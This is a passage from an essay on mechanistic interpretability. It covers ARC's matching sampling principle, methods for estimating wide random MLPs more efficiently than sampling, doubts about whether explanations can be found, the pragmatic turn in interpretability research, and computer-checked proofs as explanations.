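ARC doesn't expect people to read explanations of this kind. They could be as large as the network and just as hard to understand, and an algorithm would use them instead. ARC's conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation with which an algorithm can do at least as well as sampling. Let $M_\theta$ be a network with parameters $\theta$. Averaging its output over $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs gives an expected squared error of

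$$\varepsilon^2\,\operatorname{Var}[M_\theta(x)].$$

For instance, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this takes 10,000 runs. The algorithm must achieve an error at least this small in about the same time, using an explanation whose length is at most proportional to the number of parameters.

Under the test as stated so far, an explanation could pass by containing the answer. ARC therefore divides the input into two parts and draws one of them, the context, at random after the explanation is fixed. The algorithm then has to estimate the average output for that context. With enough possible contexts, an explanation that listed all the answers would be too long.

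The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", since otherwise sampling would trivially satisfy the principle. ARC has no formal definition of this word. In a personal overview from 2026, a researcher at ARC gives the rough rule that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network with $n$ yes-or-no inputs outputs 0 on average, but the network outputs 1 on all of the first 100 inputs checked. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic algorithm would estimate it as $100/2^n$ unless it had an explanation linking those inputs to the rest.

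A summary of the 2025 talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. That would be valuable, but one of the principle's conditions is still informal, so it can't yet serve as a formal definition.

### What ARC's methods can do so far

Calculating a neuron's average output can be more accurate than estimating it from samples. Suppose a neuron's input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the neuron replaces negative values with 0. Its average output is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. An estimate from 100 random samples would typically be off by about 0.06.

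Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, extend this approach to whole networks with random weights. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next.) They describe the activations at each layer by their cumulants, which include averages, variances, covariances and higher-order terms that measure departures from a bell curve. They calculate how each layer changes these cumulants without running any inputs through the network.

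They proved that, for a fixed number of layers, this can be faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width $n$. Reaching a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ by sampling and $n/\varepsilon^2$ by their best method. They assume that the function applied to each neuron is a polynomial and that the target error is small enough.

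In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10–100 with four. With eight, they fell behind sampling at the most detailed setting. The comparison counts arithmetic operations, and the methods do worse in actual running time because small, unoptimised steps take up most of that time.

The method did especially well on rare events. With a budget equivalent to 5,695 samples, sampling gives worse estimates than guessing zero for events rarer than about 1 in 5,695. Wu and colleagues used a similar budget to estimate probabilities 100 times smaller, with a typical error under 30%.

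The experiments show that an algorithm can estimate the behaviour of random networks, which have no learned components for an explanation to identify. Interpretability researchers, however, want to understand the structure that training adds. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, training was slightly less efficient than with the ordinary method. They suggest this may be because their guarantees don't cover partly trained networks.

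ARC acknowledged, when it announced a contest to improve these methods, that they break down as networks get deeper and that even tiny trained networks are difficult. The second phase also uses random networks, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, and has a deadline of 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

### Whether anyone could find the explanations

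An explanation is useful only if someone can find it. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by ARC's executive director, describes the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which the post calls very likely. The second is that finding an explanation of a trained network isn't much harder than training the network, which the post rates as "less than 50-50". The post gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

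Critics consider even this too optimistic. Mathematicians have long used heuristic arguments, but nobody has invented a complete formal language for them. Critics have also asked when a search for explanations should stop. A language model may follow "Barack" with "Obama" only because the words occurred together in its training data. A search for deeper reasons could waste unlimited effort on facts like this, or rediscover a physical law that the model never learned.

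ARC's 2026 overview offers a partial answer by treating data and networks differently. We can only learn how often people ask for help with homework by observation, so an algorithm may learn such facts from samples. What the network does with its inputs still needs a mechanistic explanation. This distinction makes the problem clearer, but ARC also concedes in the overview that it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case in which a network has structure to explain.

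Cryptography poses a further obstacle. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond the program's output for each input. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying them would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to build the explanation during training, by recording structure as it appears. This may be the right approach, but it would not explain networks that are already trained, unless someone had kept suitable records.

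### Explanations that only have to work

Pragmatic researchers ask less of an explanation. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and would instead choose specific safety problems and measure progress on test tasks. Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), so not all researchers have abandoned it.

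Méloux and colleagues found that a small network can have thousands of valid explanations, but this poses little difficulty for the pragmatic position. A researcher who wants to stop a model from giving dangerous advice can use any explanation that leads to a working edit, without having to show that its components are unique or even that they are the network's own.

The disadvantage appears when conditions change. Suppose the probe for validity from the first section detects believability instead. If the two properties agree in 190 of 200 test arguments, the probe will be 95% accurate. If they agree only half the time in later use, its accuracy will fall to 50%. Someone who had asked what the direction represents would have tested the probe from the start on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

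A pragmatist could run the same test only to check that the probe is reliable. The two positions come closer as the tests become more varied and include interventions as well as new inputs. If a description predicted the result of every possible test, there would be little left to dispute about whether its components exist. But nobody can run every test, and the existence requirement matters because it gives people a reason to trust an explanation in cases they haven't tried. Success on a few tasks is a poor substitute, since the partly random SAEs worked as well as fully trained ones for editing a model.

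The pragmatic approach is therefore strongest where failures are common and easy to notice. If a system fails once in a million uses, 10,000 tests will almost certainly all succeed and provide little evidence about the failures.

### Proofs that nobody can follow

A computer can check a proof that no person could read. In 1976, Appel and Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. The proof gives good reason to believe the theorem, but many mathematicians complained that it didn't help them see why the theorem is true.

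Being easy to follow isn't enough to make a proof explanatory either. Anyone can follow a list of all 49 sums that the circle network gets right, but the list doesn't show why the network succeeds, whereas a short proof from the rotation does. A million-page proof that used a network's structure in the same way could still identify the real reason for the network's accuracy. On accounts that separate explanation from understanding, such as the one Erasmus and colleagues defend, the long proof would explain the network without making anyone understand it. It could therefore meet the existence requirement but fail the conveyance requirement.

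That would be enough for some purposes. An engineer who wants a limit on how often a system fails doesn't need to know the reason, as long as the proof or estimate is reliable. But an algorithm checks only what people specify. Somebody could have correctly proved that the pneumonia model was highly accurate on past patients without learning that its low risk score for asthma was misleading. A doctor who could read the model's reasons might have noticed.
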